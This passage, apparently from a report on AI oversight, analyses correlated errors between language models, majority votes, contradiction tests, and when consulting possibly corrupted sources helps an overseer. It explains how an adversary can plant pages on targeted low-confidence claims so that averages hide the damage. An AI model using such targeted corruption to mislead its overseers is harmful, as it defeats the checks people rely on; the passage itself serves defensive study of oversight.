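Asking a different model removes some of the repeated errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made the same error every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error on only 9.6%. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got an exam question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This differs from Tan and colleagues' figure partly because a multiple-choice question leaves few ways to be wrong. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer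 on 98.4% of questions, but an overseer could not tell from the vote which model that was.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a share

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

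Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Both would accept 4% of false claims if their errors were unrelated, and 8.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3.

Choosing models from different families helped only a little. In one comparison of judgments read from the models' activations, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. An overseer may gain more by choosing a second model for its accuracy.

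An overseer with no trusted source can still catch some errors that two models share by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. If both accept that the library opened before 1940 and also that it opened in 1940 or later, both must be wrong about one of the two. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims two models jointly accepted were false, but this test could prove only that at least 11% were. The test misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers don't contradict each other.

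Agreement between models can still be useful when their errors differ enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that a panel of separately trained models can then be good at selecting correct answers, but an overseer needs labelled examples to find out whether the errors differ. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) instead uses several models in training, rewarding answers that help predict other models' answers. This restored most of the truthfulness a model had lost through deliberately harmful training. But a mistake common to all the models would also help predict their answers, so the method may not remove it.

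### When an untrusted source is better than none

Suppose an overseer judges 60% of claims correctly alone, 80% with a clean source and 30% with a corrupted one. The last figure is below 50% because a planted page points towards the wrong answer. If a share *q* of sources is corrupted and the overseer can't tell which, accuracy with sources is

0.80(1 − *q*) + 0.30*q* = 0.80 − 0.50*q*

This is higher than 0.60 as long as *q* is below 0.40, so consulting sources pays if fewer than 40% are corrupted. In general, with accuracy *a* alone, *c* with a clean source and *b* with a corrupted one, the break-even share is

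(*c* − *a*) / (*c* − *b*)

An overseer who is right 75% of the time alone should stop consulting these sources once 10% are corrupted. A model with a good memory therefore has less reason to use doubtful sources than a model with a poor one. An overseer who can recognise corrupted sources can tolerate more of them. If the first overseer could spot and ignore half of the corrupted sources, its accuracy on the affected claims would be 45% instead of 30%, and it would benefit from consulting sources until 57% were corrupted.

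An adversary will target the claims it most wants the overseer to get wrong, but the calculation assumes corruption is random. Suppose the adversary corrupts the sources for 100 of 1,000 claims.

| | Mistakes alone | Mistakes with sources |
|---|---|---|
| 900 other claims | 360 | 180 |
| 100 targeted claims | 40 | 70 |
| All claims | 400 | 250 |

Only 10% of the sources are corrupted, and consulting them reduces the total number of mistakes. The overseer makes 30 more mistakes on the targeted claims but 180 fewer on the others. If a mistake on a targeted claim is more than six times as harmful as one on another claim, the overseer would do better without the sources.

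Hu and Su measured a similar effect with their invented conversations. An attacker who didn't know the right answers targeted the 10% of questions on which the models were least confident. On those questions, the share of shortlists that included the right answer fell from 92% to 52%. Across all questions it fell by only 4 percentage points, which an overseer watching the average could easily overlook.

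It is safer to estimate the corrupted share separately for claims that someone has a reason to falsify. An overseer can also let an untrusted source block claims but never approve them. A planted page then can't lead the overseer to accept a false claim they would have rejected alone, although it can still lead them to reject true ones.
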